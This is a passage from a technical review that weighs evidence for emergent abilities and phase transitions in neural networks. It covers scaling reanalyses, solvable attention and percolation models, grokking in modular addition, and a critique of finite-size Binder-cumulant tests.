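The result is nevertheless weaker evidence for a phase transition than the word "threshold" suggests. Performance climbs gradually as the loss falls below 2.2, so the curve has at most a kink, as in the random graph, and no jump. If we treat the loss as the control parameter and the number of parameters as the size variable, a phase transition should make the curves for the three models steepen with size. Instead they coincide, as they would in a crossover. A true kink would look the same if its rounding were too slight to see at any of the three sizes, so the data don't rule one out. The result also doesn't settle the arithmetic case, because Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the exam questions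 and scored the word problems by exact match.

Other evidence suggests that sharp changes can persist when the score is continuous. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The change was visible in the loss on new examples, and it appeared when the researchers varied either the mixture or the model size. The survey also covers work in which repeated runs at one model size split into two groups under a continuous score.

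Averaging over questions can produce a misleading threshold too. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* sorts the questions in a benchmark by difficulty and reports that, as models get larger, performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy ones rises, dips, and then improves steadily. At first the two trends cancel, so the overall score looks flat even though performance on both groups is changing considerably. The score rises sharply once performance on the easy questions recovers.

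The broadest evidence against sharp thresholds comes from Sun and Wang's (2025) reanalysis of public leaderboards, as summarized by Berti and colleagues. It covers 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores show no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve. The curves are continuous and often wavy, and the gains level off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones.

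This method favors a smooth result in two ways. It fits smooth curves to the data, so a true step would appear as a slope. It also pools models from many developers. If every family improved suddenly but at a different size, the pooled curve would still be gradual, just as averaging over seeds hides jumps that happen at different times. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, identify training type and architecture, along with scale, as strong influences on scores, so any thresholds would likely differ between families. The reanalysis is good evidence that language models in general don't gain an ability at one particular parameter count, but it has little bearing on whether scores rise sharply within one family.

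### Many abrupt gains in one smooth loss

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on the task falls smoothly. They support this with scaling laws, which describe how a model's average loss declines as a power of its size, training data or computation. But an average can be smooth even if none of its parts are. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how this could happen.

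They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the network has either learned a skill or has not. Some skills are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequencies follow a power law: the skill with rank $k$ helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Suppose every skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After a network has learned the first $K$ skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

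$$\sum_{k>K} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{K^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $K$ is proportional to $N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is a scaling law. The individual steps are hard to see because learning skill $k$ removes only about $\alpha/k$ of the remaining loss. For $\alpha = 0.4$, learning the hundredth skill removes about 0.4 percent.

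To show that real networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker indicating which subtask applies. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask appears about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common.

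The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and varied the amount of training data from ten thousand to five million examples. Average loss fell roughly as a power of network size, data and training time. On each subtask, however, loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and the drop tended to come later for rarer subtasks.

The measure here is the loss itself, which has no threshold, and the abruptness comes from the problem. Knowing only two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer, so a network that uses only those two can do no better than chance, and a finer score would reveal no partial success. On addition problems, by contrast, a model that gets four out of five digits right has partly succeeded, but exact match hides this. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) builds on the same task and likewise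 describes a separate sharp fall in loss for each parity.

The experiment does not show that these drops are phase transitions in the strict sense, because Michaud and colleagues used 100 bits with sets of three throughout, so there are no curves for different problem sizes to compare. Their results were also noisier for network size than for data, and they suggest that a network's initial parameters influence which subtasks it learns.

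Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is more tentative. They measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in seven models from EleutherAI's openly available Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the layers that encode words. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as the combined effect of many skills. This interpretation can fit any smooth curve, because enough small steps can imitate one, and they admit that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so the abrupt drops could be noise, and among 10 million tokens some will look abrupt by chance.

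The Pythia results reveal a gap in the smooth account of arithmetic. Average loss in the first six models fell with an exponent of 0.083. In the exact-match formula, that exponent would stretch the rise from 10 to 90 percent over a factor of about $10^{16}$ in model size. Matching the GPT-3 figures requires an exponent near 0.9. The loss on the digits of a sum must therefore have fallen far faster than the loss on text in general, and the scaling law for average loss cannot explain why. Something about addition made the models improve quickly over a fairly narrow range of sizes. They may have acquired a skill, or several closely spaced ones, of the kind that Michaud and colleagues propose, or they may have improved through a gradual process that happens to be fast.

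### What outputs reveal about a mechanism

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, and they say their paper does not show that such abilities are impossible. Even a continuous score can misrepresent how the circuit behind it grew.

Suppose a circuit for addition raises the correct digit's logit, the score the network assigns to it internally, to $z$ above the logits of the nine wrong digits. The probability of the correct digit is then $1/(1 + 9e^{-z})$. This is 0.1 without the circuit, 0.5 at $z = 2.2$ and 0.9 at $z = 4.4$, after which it can rise by at most 0.1 more. A circuit that strengthens at a constant rate would thus produce an S-shaped curve in the probability per token, and exact match would make the lower part of the curve steeper still. A jump in the outputs would therefore not show that the circuit had changed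 suddenly.

A score without a jump also doesn't show that the underlying mechanism developed gradually. A network may already answer many sums correctly from memory or by rough rules when a general method forms. If the network first uses that method on those same sums, its outputs will hardly change, however suddenly the method formed. The method may also form abruptly but apply to only a few of the test questions, so the average score will rise only a little.

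Berti and colleagues draw on Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. Settling it, they argue, requires identifying a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behavior without reference to the individual parameters. Researchers have begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei catalogued remain untested in this way. Barez and colleagues report sharp transitions in the losses on single examples and in internal representations during individual training runs, but leave open which changes in behavior reflect a change of mechanism. For arithmetic in GPT-3, Schaeffer and colleagues worked from the answers that OpenAI's public interface returned, so they did not measure a circuit at any model size.

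## Attention and percolation models whose thresholds can be calculated

For a very simple network, researchers can calculate which mechanism the network uses in the limit of infinite size and where that mechanism changes. Nobody can do this for GPT-3. Simulations are then needed only to check that finite networks approach the calculated result. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) did this calculation for an attention head in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. They track the head's internal parameters as well as its errors, so the transition they find is a change in mechanism.

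### Attending by position or by meaning

An attention head can select tokens by their position (for example, always the preceding token) or by their content. Cui and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects which of the two a head learns.

Their network has one head and reads sentences of just two tokens. Each token is a list of $d$ random numbers, $x_1$ or $x_2$. To let the head tell the positions apart, the network adds a fixed vector $p$ to the first token and subtracts it from the second. The head then computes a score for each pair of positions,

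$$s_{ij} \propto \big(q\cdot(x_i + p_i)\big)\,\big(q\cdot(x_j + p_j)\big), \qquad p_1 = p,\quad p_2 = -p,$$

and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Its output at each position is the weighted average of the two resulting vectors. Training adjusts only the vector $q$.

If $q$ points along $p$, the scores have a fixed part that depends only on position. This part is positive when a token is paired with itself and negative when it is paired with a different token. If $q$ is perpendicular to $p$, the scores depend only on the tokens' contents.

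The correct outputs come from a rule that mixes both kinds of attention. A share $1-\omega$ of the attention depends on the tokens' contents, through a hidden vector $q_\star$. The remaining share $\omega$ comes from a fixed table that gives each token a weight of 60 percent on itself and 40 percent on the other token. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, the rule goes from depending only on content to depending only on position.

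Training minimizes the squared error on $n$ example sentences, plus a penalty on large values of $q$. The hidden vector has $d$ unknown components, so the number of examples needed to find it grows in proportion to $d$. Cui and colleagues therefore let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity together while holding $\alpha = n/d$ fixed. This gives them a size variable, $d$, and a separate control parameter, $\alpha$.

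The order parameters are two overlaps, which measure how far the trained $q$ lines up with the hidden vector and with the positional one:

$$\theta \propto \frac{q\cdot q_\star}{d}, \qquad m = \frac{q\cdot p}{d}.$$

In the infinite limit, differences between random training sets no longer matter. The overlaps take definite values that solve a closed set of equations whose size does not grow with $d$. Cui and colleagues found two relevant solutions. In the positional solution, $m$ is positive and $\theta$ is zero. In the semantic solution, $m$ is zero and $\theta$ is positive. Each is a minimum of the training loss, so any small change to $q$ increases it.

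The threshold $\alpha_c$ is the value of $\alpha$ at which the two minima have equal training loss. The positional minimum is lower below $\alpha_c$, and the semantic minimum is lower above it. There is no simple formula for $\alpha_c$, so Cui and colleagues compute it numerically as a function of $\omega$. It rises with $\omega$ because the hidden vector is harder to detect when the fixed table dominates.

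At $\alpha_c$, the best solution's $\theta$ jumps from zero to a positive value and its $m$ drops to zero. The lowest achievable training loss is continuous there but has a kink, because a different minimum becomes the lowest. Cui and colleagues show that this loss equals the free energy of a corresponding physical system at zero temperature, so the switch fits the textbook definition of a first-order transition. The result is not quite a theorem, because the derivation assumes that a certain iterative algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues also claim that the best solution is always one of these two only because they found none with a lower loss.

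### How finite networks compare

To check the theory, Cui and colleagues trained networks with $d = 1{,}000$ by gradient descent. For $\omega = 0.3$, with 24 repeats per point, the losses, overlaps and test errors agreed well with the calculated curves.

The agreement on the overlaps is weaker evidence for the calculated threshold than it looks. Cui and colleagues started $q$ at $p$ when $\alpha$ was below that threshold and at $q_\star$ when it was above, so the measured overlaps were bound to jump near it. The training losses are a fairer test, because Cui and colleagues trained from both starting points across a grid of $\alpha$ and $\omega$. The measured difference in final loss between the two minima followed the prediction.

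They also varied the size $d$, running 30 networks at each of ten values between 10 and 500, all at $\alpha = 1.5$. As $d$ grew, the overlaps in each minimum clustered more tightly and the test error approached its calculated value. This confirms that finite networks converge to the predicted limit at one value of $\alpha$. It doesn't show that the switch sharpens with size, which would require curves against $\alpha$ for several values of $d$. The evidence for a jump comes from the theory, which the simulations support.

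The test error drops noticeably when the semantic solution takes over, but comparing the attention head with a simpler model would put this change at too high a value of $\alpha$. Cui and colleagues also trained a linear layer, which mixes the two tokens with fixed weights and can therefore use only their positions. For $\omega = 0.3$, this layer beat the attention head everywhere below $\alpha_c$. The head overtook it only at a second threshold, which was never below $\alpha_c$ in any setting they tried.

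Accuracy can also fail to distinguish between mechanisms. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often each letter occurs in a sequence of 15 letters. They first blocked its access to either the positions or the letters, then removed the block and checked that the solution remained. In one version, attention was almost independent of the letters, and a later layer did the counting. In the other, identical letters attended to one another. Both versions were right nearly 100 percent of the time, so a plot of accuracy could not have revealed a switch between them.

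### The best solution and the one that training finds

The threshold $\alpha_c$ is where the lowest-loss solution switches between positional and semantic. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so it can settle in the positional minimum when the semantic one is lower, or the reverse. This is the hysteresis expected near a first-order transition.

No real training run can start at $q_\star$, because that is the vector training is meant to find. Cui and colleagues also tried random starting points, using Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 100$, some runs ended in the semantic minimum and others in the positional one. In larger networks, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. An experimenter who trained such networks on increasing amounts of data might see the mixture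 of mechanisms across seeds change, with no switch at $\alpha_c$. If the seeds fell into two groups, that would show that two minima exist, but not that the amount of data is at its critical value.

The transition seems robust to some changes in the network. In experiments with five repeats per point, it moved to larger $\alpha$ when the two tokens were correlated and when the head had separate vectors for the two sides of the score, as ordinary attention does. Adding a trainable value matrix, which transforms the tokens before the head averages them, made little difference. The boundary became less clean when the head had two trainable vectors instead of one. These runs again began near the known solutions, and Cui and colleagues did not calculate thresholds for these variants.

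Later work has moved toward deeper networks and the training process. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) analyzes several stacked attention layers, again with few trainable directions per layer and the number of examples proportional to the dimension. It calculates how well any learner could do with the available data, and how well the best efficient algorithm known, approximate message passing, does. Both calculations give sharp thresholds for the amount of data needed to beat random guessing. The threshold for the efficient algorithm is closer to practice than the one for the lowest possible loss, but developers don't use this algorithm to train language models.

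*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) follows several heads in one layer through training and finds that they start out alike and then quickly specialize. The paper conjectures that, as the dimension of the data goes to infinity and with time suitably rescaled, the moment of specialization becomes the same in every run and the change around it becomes sharp. Training time is the control parameter here, and dimension is the size variable. The paper also describes a sharp transition in partly realistic data of fixed dimension, in the limit of ever smaller training steps.

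### Percolation in an invented language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, start from an actual transformer and look for a solvable model that describes it. They argue that an ability should be called emergent only if performance improves suddenly on several tasks together, not just one, and does so when the network learns some structure in the data that all of those tasks depend on.

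To know what that structure is, they invented a language. Its grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and other constraints determine which words can go together. In the main setting, 900 entities (the nouns) and 18,000 properties fall into ten classes, so that a telephone, for example, can't walk. Any property of a class is valid for any entity in it, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15 percent of those properties, so the network must infer the rest.

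They trained a transformer with two layers, each with two attention heads, on fresh sentences at every step, and averaged the results over three seeds. It learned to generate sentences, unscramble them, and write sentences containing given words. It learned grammar first, within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, the share of sentences in which subject, verb and object fitted together rose from almost zero to almost 100 percent. The loss dropped at the same point, so the scoring method did not create this jump.

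The network took much longer to learn the constraints on descriptive properties. Accuracy stayed just above 10 percent, the chance level for ten classes, for roughly 10,000 steps, then began to climb, eventually reaching 30 or 35 percent. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network that only memorized the pairs it had seen would have scored about 15 percent at that point and 20 percent at best. They conclude that the network had begun to infer which unseen pairs were valid.

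Their explanation uses a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other and a link for every pair seen in training. Suppose the network has read about a tall man, a stoic man and a tall lawyer. The shared property "tall" connects the lawyer to the man, and through him to "stoic", so a stoic lawyer is plausible even if no sentence mentions one. The network can make such inferences only within a cluster of connected nodes. It can't generalize far while the clusters are small, but once a giant cluster forms, it can in principle work out the whole class. The study of when such a cluster forms is called percolation.

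The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let $E$ be the number of entities, $K$ the number of properties and $p$ the probability that any given pair is linked. An entity then has about $Kp$ properties, and each of those leads on to about $Ep$ other entities. Clusters keep growing if the product of these two numbers exceeds one, so the threshold is

$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}},$$

which corresponds to about $\sqrt{EK}$ links, or 4,000 for the main setting. Just above it, the giant cluster's share of the nodes grows in proportion to $p - p_c$, with a kink and no jump, as in the random graph with only one kind of node. Since each training step adds new pairs, Lubana and colleagues predict that the number of steps before accuracy starts to climb is proportional to $\sqrt{EK}$.

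They tested this by varying the number of descriptive properties from 14,800 to 38,800 with the number of entities fixed. They divided the number of training steps by different powers of $K$ and looked for the power that made the curves line up:

| Measure | Predicted power of $K$ | Power that aligned the curves | Implied delay from 14,800 to 38,800 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, and fit of subject, verb and object | 0 | 0 | none |
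| Fit of descriptive properties | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Unscrambling, 900 entities | none given | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling, 1,800 entities | none given | about 2 | 6.9 times |

The first two rows support the theory, which implied that descriptive properties should delay only the learning of descriptive constraints. The exponent of 0.5 also held with 1,800 entities and with two classes instead of ten. The results for unscrambling remain unexplained. Lubana and colleagues suspect that the network also has to learn a circuit for reordering words, and that this interacts with the complexity of the language.

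Even for the descriptive constraints, the collapse is approximate, and they did not measure the theory's order parameter. They had no practical way to determine which entities and properties a network had joined into one cluster, so they used accuracy, probabilities and similar scores instead. For some of these, they also rescaled the vertical axis by a power of $K$. After this rescaling, any exponent between 0.5 and 1 gave a reasonable collapse for the average probability of valid words, and they preferred 0.5 because it aligned the onsets better on the original vertical axis. The percolation theory is also exact only for a network that can follow links through any number of steps.

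The absolute timing raises a further problem. Each training step shows the network 128 sentences, of which about a quarter describe an entity, so 4,000 different pairs appear within about 130 steps. Accuracy started to climb only after roughly 10,000 steps. This doesn't refute the prediction, which concerned only how the onset scales, but the network evidently needs more than one example of a pair. In their estimate for memorization, Lubana and colleagues assume that it needs at least four. On that assumption, by a rough count, 4,000 pairs would each have appeared four times by chance after about 7,300 steps, which is close to the observed onset. But the onset would then grow roughly as $K^{0.85}$ instead of $K^{0.5}$, so the link between the graph's threshold and the network's behavior is not yet fully understood.

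The collapse also doesn't show whether the change becomes sharper. Curves that coincide once the number of steps is divided by $\sqrt{K}$ all have the same relative width, as do the exact-match curves for longer answers. Percolation theory predicts sharpening only if both sides of the graph grow. The experiment fixes the number of entities at 900, or 90 per class, so adding properties can't bring the graph close to its infinite limit. It therefore confirms a predicted shift but doesn't test for a singularity.

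### A finite-size test next to a calculated limit

The associative memories in *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?*, whose loss of recall at high load passed the finite-size tests, also have a calculated limit. The order parameter is the overlap between the network's state and the pattern it should recall, which is 1 for perfect recall and near 0 for none. The simulated networks have three layers of up to 500 neurons each. They receive 30 noisy copies of each pattern, never the original.

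The study plots the overlap against the storage load for several network sizes, together with the curve calculated for infinitely many neurons. The finite-size tests agree with this theory on networks of only a few hundred neurons per layer, which gives some reassurance about using them where no theory exists.

The theory is exact only if replica symmetry holds, which means roughly that independent copies of the network with the same stored patterns all resemble one another to the same degree. According to the study, this assumption is likely to fail near the point where the network starts to freeze into states unrelated to any single pattern, so the true threshold there may differ somewhat from the calculated one.

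The tests also do not establish whether the transition is first-order or continuous. The study reports that the Binder cumulants cross but does not discuss whether they also have a minimum, as they would at a first-order transition. It describes the growth of the susceptibility peak as consistent with a power law but does not give the exponent, which would have helped to distinguish the two.

### Predicted and fitted thresholds

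Most network studies have no theory that predicts the threshold, so they must estimate it from their own data. Bi and colleagues, studying modular addition, take the critical share of training data from the point where the cumulant curves cross, and check that the crossing does not drift significantly with size. This is standard practice in physics, but it means that the same curves are used both to locate the transition and as evidence for it.

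A prediction made in advance removes some of this circularity. Cui and colleagues calculate $\alpha_c$ with no adjustable constants, so the simulated losses could have crossed at a different value. Lubana and colleagues fix an exponent in advance and leave the position of the onset free. This prediction is weaker, but it could also have failed. Their curves for unscrambling collapsed more cleanly than the ones for descriptive constraints, but with an exponent that nobody had predicted and that changed with the number of entities. If they had only fitted the exponent, without predicting it first, they could have presented unscrambling as their best evidence for percolation.

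Calculating the limit also shows whether the infinite system has a singularity, which data from a few sizes can't establish. How well this result applies to the network depends on how closely the theory matches it. The two are nearly identical in Cui and colleagues' work, while Lubana and colleagues use the graph as an analogy for what the transformer does.

The thresholds do not carry over to large language models. Cui and colleagues could define their limit because they knew the rule behind the data and could increase $d$ and $n$ while keeping everything else the same. They note that no workable definition of such a limit exists for the models studied in research on real circuits. Several of their tests also used only 1.5 or 2 training sentences per dimension, while a large language model has thousands of dimensions and trains on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Lubana and colleagues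 knew the graph of valid pairs because they had built it, but no one has a comparable graph for web text. They leave open whether researchers could identify such structures in the checkpoints of the Pythia models and use them to predict when an ability will appear.

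## Modular addition: a finite-size test of delayed generalization

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed modulus $p$ and keeping the remainder. With $p = 113$, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only $p^2$ ordered pairs, 12,769 in this case, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. Small networks soon get every training pair right while failing on the unseen ones. If training continues, accuracy on the unseen pairs eventually rises sharply to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking.

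Modular addition is unusually convenient for a finite-size test because researchers know the circuit behind it in detail and can enlarge the task by choosing a larger prime for $p$.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the pairs. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn. The attention heads and the neurons after them combine the two inputs through the identity

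$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$

with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and its companion for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, the right answer would win by only a small margin, because some wrong answer is one 113th of a turn away and has a cosine of 0.998. The network used five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer with a cosine near 1 at one of them has a low cosine at others.

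Both correlations and interventions support this mechanism. The five cosines account for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose significantly. When they deleted everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had only been adding noise.

### Growth before the jump

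Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies in the finished network, then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, computed with only those frequencies kept in the outputs, measures how well the circuit would do on its own. Excluded loss, computed on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed, measures how much the network still relies on memorization.

The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching from memorized answers to the circuit. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. By then the circuit was largely in place, and weight decay, a steady pressure toward smaller parameters, was removing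 the memorized solution.

Barez and colleagues still give this as the accepted account in November 2026. They add that the general circuit replaces the memorizing one because it gets the same result with smaller parameters, which weight decay favors. This explanation predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples. Later experiments confirmed the effect. This is half of a hysteresis test. The other half would compare the amount of data at which networks lose the general solution with the amount at which they first find it.

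The hidden progress shows that the circuit in these networks did not form suddenly when test accuracy jumped. The measures work only in retrospect, though, because they require knowing the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general notion of criticality that would predict when the jump will come. Their main analysis follows one network at one modulus, so it can't show how the change depends on size.

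Training loss is no guide to the timing either. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) trained networks with three and four layers on moduli 47 and 61. In 155 of 160 runs, at least three quarters of the rise in accuracy on unseen pairs fell within a stretch in which the training loss did not fall, along with other changes that the researchers had specified before the runs. (The study's primary criterion held in only 9 of them.)

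The amount of training data determines whether generalization is delayed. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test loss fall together when there is enough data, but that the network only memorizes when there is too little. There must be some boundary between these two cases, and a finite-size test should check whether it becomes sharper as $p$ grows.

### The experiment of Bi and colleagues

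Bi and colleagues studied this question in March 2026. They used the same transformer for every run, with two layers, four attention heads and a width of 128, and trained it for up to 40,000 steps. The size variable is $p$, and the control parameter is $f$, the fraction of the $p^2$ pairs used for training. For each combination of $p$ and $f$, they chose the training pairs once and repeated the run with 50 seeds, so these runs share the same data and differ only in their starting parameters and the course of optimization.

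For the order parameter, they pass up to 7,600 unseen pairs through the trained network and record the activations just before the output layer, which are 128 numbers for each pair. The covariance matrix of these numbers has 128 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations along one direction, with the largest first. The spectral head–tail contrast is

$$m = \ln\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_5}{\lambda_6 + \dots + \lambda_{128}}.$$

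$m$ is zero when five directions account for half the variance, and it grows as the activations concentrate in fewer directions, which is roughly what should happen when a few waves replace memorized answers. Bi and colleagues average $m$ over the last 40 measurements of a run, so it describes the end of training, not the moment of generalization.

This is a better order parameter than test accuracy because it has no pass/fail threshold and is measured inside the network, but it is still an indirect measure of the circuit. Bi and colleagues got consistent results when they contrasted the top three or top five directions with the rest, but a weaker separation with the top ten. The top ten might have been expected to work best, because the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, which together occupy ten directions.

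They ran a broad sweep first, and then a finer one near the apparent boundary with larger primes:

| | Broad sweep | Sweep near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favor of a power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
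| Lowest value of the Binder cumulant, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

In the first test, the raw curves of $m$ against $f$ get steeper as $p$ grows, with no fitting or rescaling. The Binder curves for different primes cross near a common fraction, and the crossings show no significant drift with size in either sweep. The peak of the variance across seeds grows with $p$, and a power law describes this growth better than a curve that levels off. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the broad sweep. Bi and colleagues conclude that the data support a transition and count strongly against a smooth crossover.

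They do not settle whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In the broad sweep, the lowest value of the Binder cumulant extrapolates to about zero, which they take as tentative evidence for a continuous transition. In the finer sweep, the lowest value turned negative for the two largest primes, as it might near a first-order transition, but the seeds did not split into two groups.

A negative minimum in the Binder cumulant is weak evidence of a first-order transition at this sample size. If 48 of 50 seeds have the same contrast and the other two have four times as much, the cumulant is −0.46 even without a second phase. Bi and colleagues therefore checked the effect of trimming extreme seeds, and they decline to infer a first-order transition from the minimum alone.

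### What a crossing means for a positive quantity

In a magnet, the Binder cumulant $U_4$ goes from 0 on one side of the transition to 2/3 on the other, so curves that steepen with size must cross. Canossa therefore treats a unique crossing as confirmation of a continuous transition. The contrast $m$ behaves differently because its average is nonzero on both sides.

Write $m = \mu(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\mu$ is the mean over seeds and $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. Let $r$ be the average of $\varepsilon^2$, which is the variance divided by the squared mean. If the spread is small, terms beyond $\varepsilon^2$ are negligible and

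$$\langle m^2\rangle = \mu^2(1+r), \qquad \langle m^4\rangle \approx \mu^4(1+6r).$$

The ratio $\langle m^4\rangle/\langle m^2\rangle^2$ is then about $1 + 4r$, so

$$U_4 \approx \frac{2}{3} - \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2}.$$

This holds on both sides of the boundary. With seeds that scatter by 5 percent around their mean, $U_4$ is 0.663, and with 10 percent it is 0.653. Each curve therefore starts near 2/3, dips where the seeds disagree most, and returns to near 2/3. (At the bottom of the dip the spread need not be small, and the formula no longer applies.)

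Where the formula holds, two of these curves cross wherever the relative variance is the same for both sizes, which can happen without a critical point. Two dips of identical shape, one centered at $f = 0.40$ and the other at 0.42, cross at 0.41. If one dip is deeper and narrower, they cross twice, once on each flank. A change whose location shifts slightly with $p$ can therefore produce crossings near where a critical point would be expected.

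Bi and colleagues know that the plateaus of 0 and 2/3 do not apply, and they call their cumulant "Binder-like". They argue that the curves still cross, because the scaling form makes them meet at the critical fraction even for a positive quantity. This is correct, but it does not show that a crossing implies a transition. Evidence for a transition would be many pairs of sizes crossing at the same point, much more tightly than the dips in their curves alone would require.

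The reported spreads do not clearly show that. The finer sweep only covers fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, so every crossing has to fall in that range. If crossings landed there at random, their standard deviation would be 0.029. The reported 0.019, if it is a standard deviation, is only somewhat smaller. The fall from 0.057 to 0.019 also reflects the move from a grid with steps of at least 0.05 to one with steps of 0.01. The reported spreads also leave out some crossings, because Bi and colleagues keep only those on what they call the dominant branch. For addition, their original analysis put the broad sweep's crossing at 0.411, compared with 0.390 for the selected branch, and this difference is larger than the spread reported for the finer sweep.

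The choice of zero for $m$ is another difficulty. Adding a constant to $m$ changes its mean but not its variance, and so shifts $U_4$ and the points where its curves cross. In a magnet, symmetry sets the zero, but here $m$ is zero when five directions happen to hold half the variance. The contrast can also be negative, although Bi and colleagues treat it as positive. It would be −3.2 if all 128 directions held equal variance.

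Subtracting the mean first would fix this. *Symmetry-breaking phase transition in a dynamical decision model* (2011) defines the cumulant for a centered variable. The cumulant would then measure only the shape of the distribution, and its value would no longer depend on the choice of zero. However, the estimate would be less precise, with a standard error of about 0.23 for 50 normally distributed seeds.

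Crossings have misled physicists even in models of magnets. *Finite temperature phase transition in the two-dimension Randomly Coupled Ferromagnet* describes one case in which the curves crossed for samples up to 12 sites across, but in larger samples the crossing moved to lower temperatures and became poorly defined. In *Two temperature scales in the Ising model on the {5,4} hyperbolic lattice* (2026), the crossing is real but marks a temperature other than the transition temperature. To discard accidental crossings, that study fits a straight line to the difference between two curves around each candidate and keeps the candidate whose slope is largest relative to its error. The uncertainty of its crossings grew more than tenfold from the smallest pair of lattices to the largest.

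### The peak in the variance

The other main argument concerns the susceptibility. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance of $m$ by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the system size, so they are tracking the variance times a constant. In the textbook cases, the variance's peak stays constant or falls with system size, but here it grows.

The scale of $m$, a logarithm with no upper limit, is a likely contributor. Bi and colleagues note that the curves for the largest primes shift upward as well as getting steeper. If the gap between the low and high values of $m$ were 50% wider for large primes than for small ones, the variance would more than double even if the crossover were otherwise unchanged. Dividing $m$ by the height of its rise at each prime would remove this effect.

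To decide between growth and saturation, they fit the peak heights $\chi$ with two formulas,

$$\chi \propto p^{\,g} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \chi \propto 1 - e^{-bp},$$

and compare them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both formulas have two parameters, so the penalty cancels and the difference is $n\ln(S_2/S_1)$, where $n$ is the number of data points and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the squared errors of the two fits. With one point per prime, a difference of 11.4 means that the saturating curve has 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. In the finer sweep, 16.8 means 16 times the error, though on only six points.

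The saturating curve fits badly, but it is only one of many curves that level off. It starts from zero and bends downward everywhere, so it can't fit faster-than-linear growth. A peak that rose slowly, then quickly, and flattened only beyond $p = 397$ would favor the power law over this curve just as strongly. Bi and colleagues call this curve a minimal alternative and say they haven't tested every possible crossover.

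### Fixed width, fixed training time and a short range

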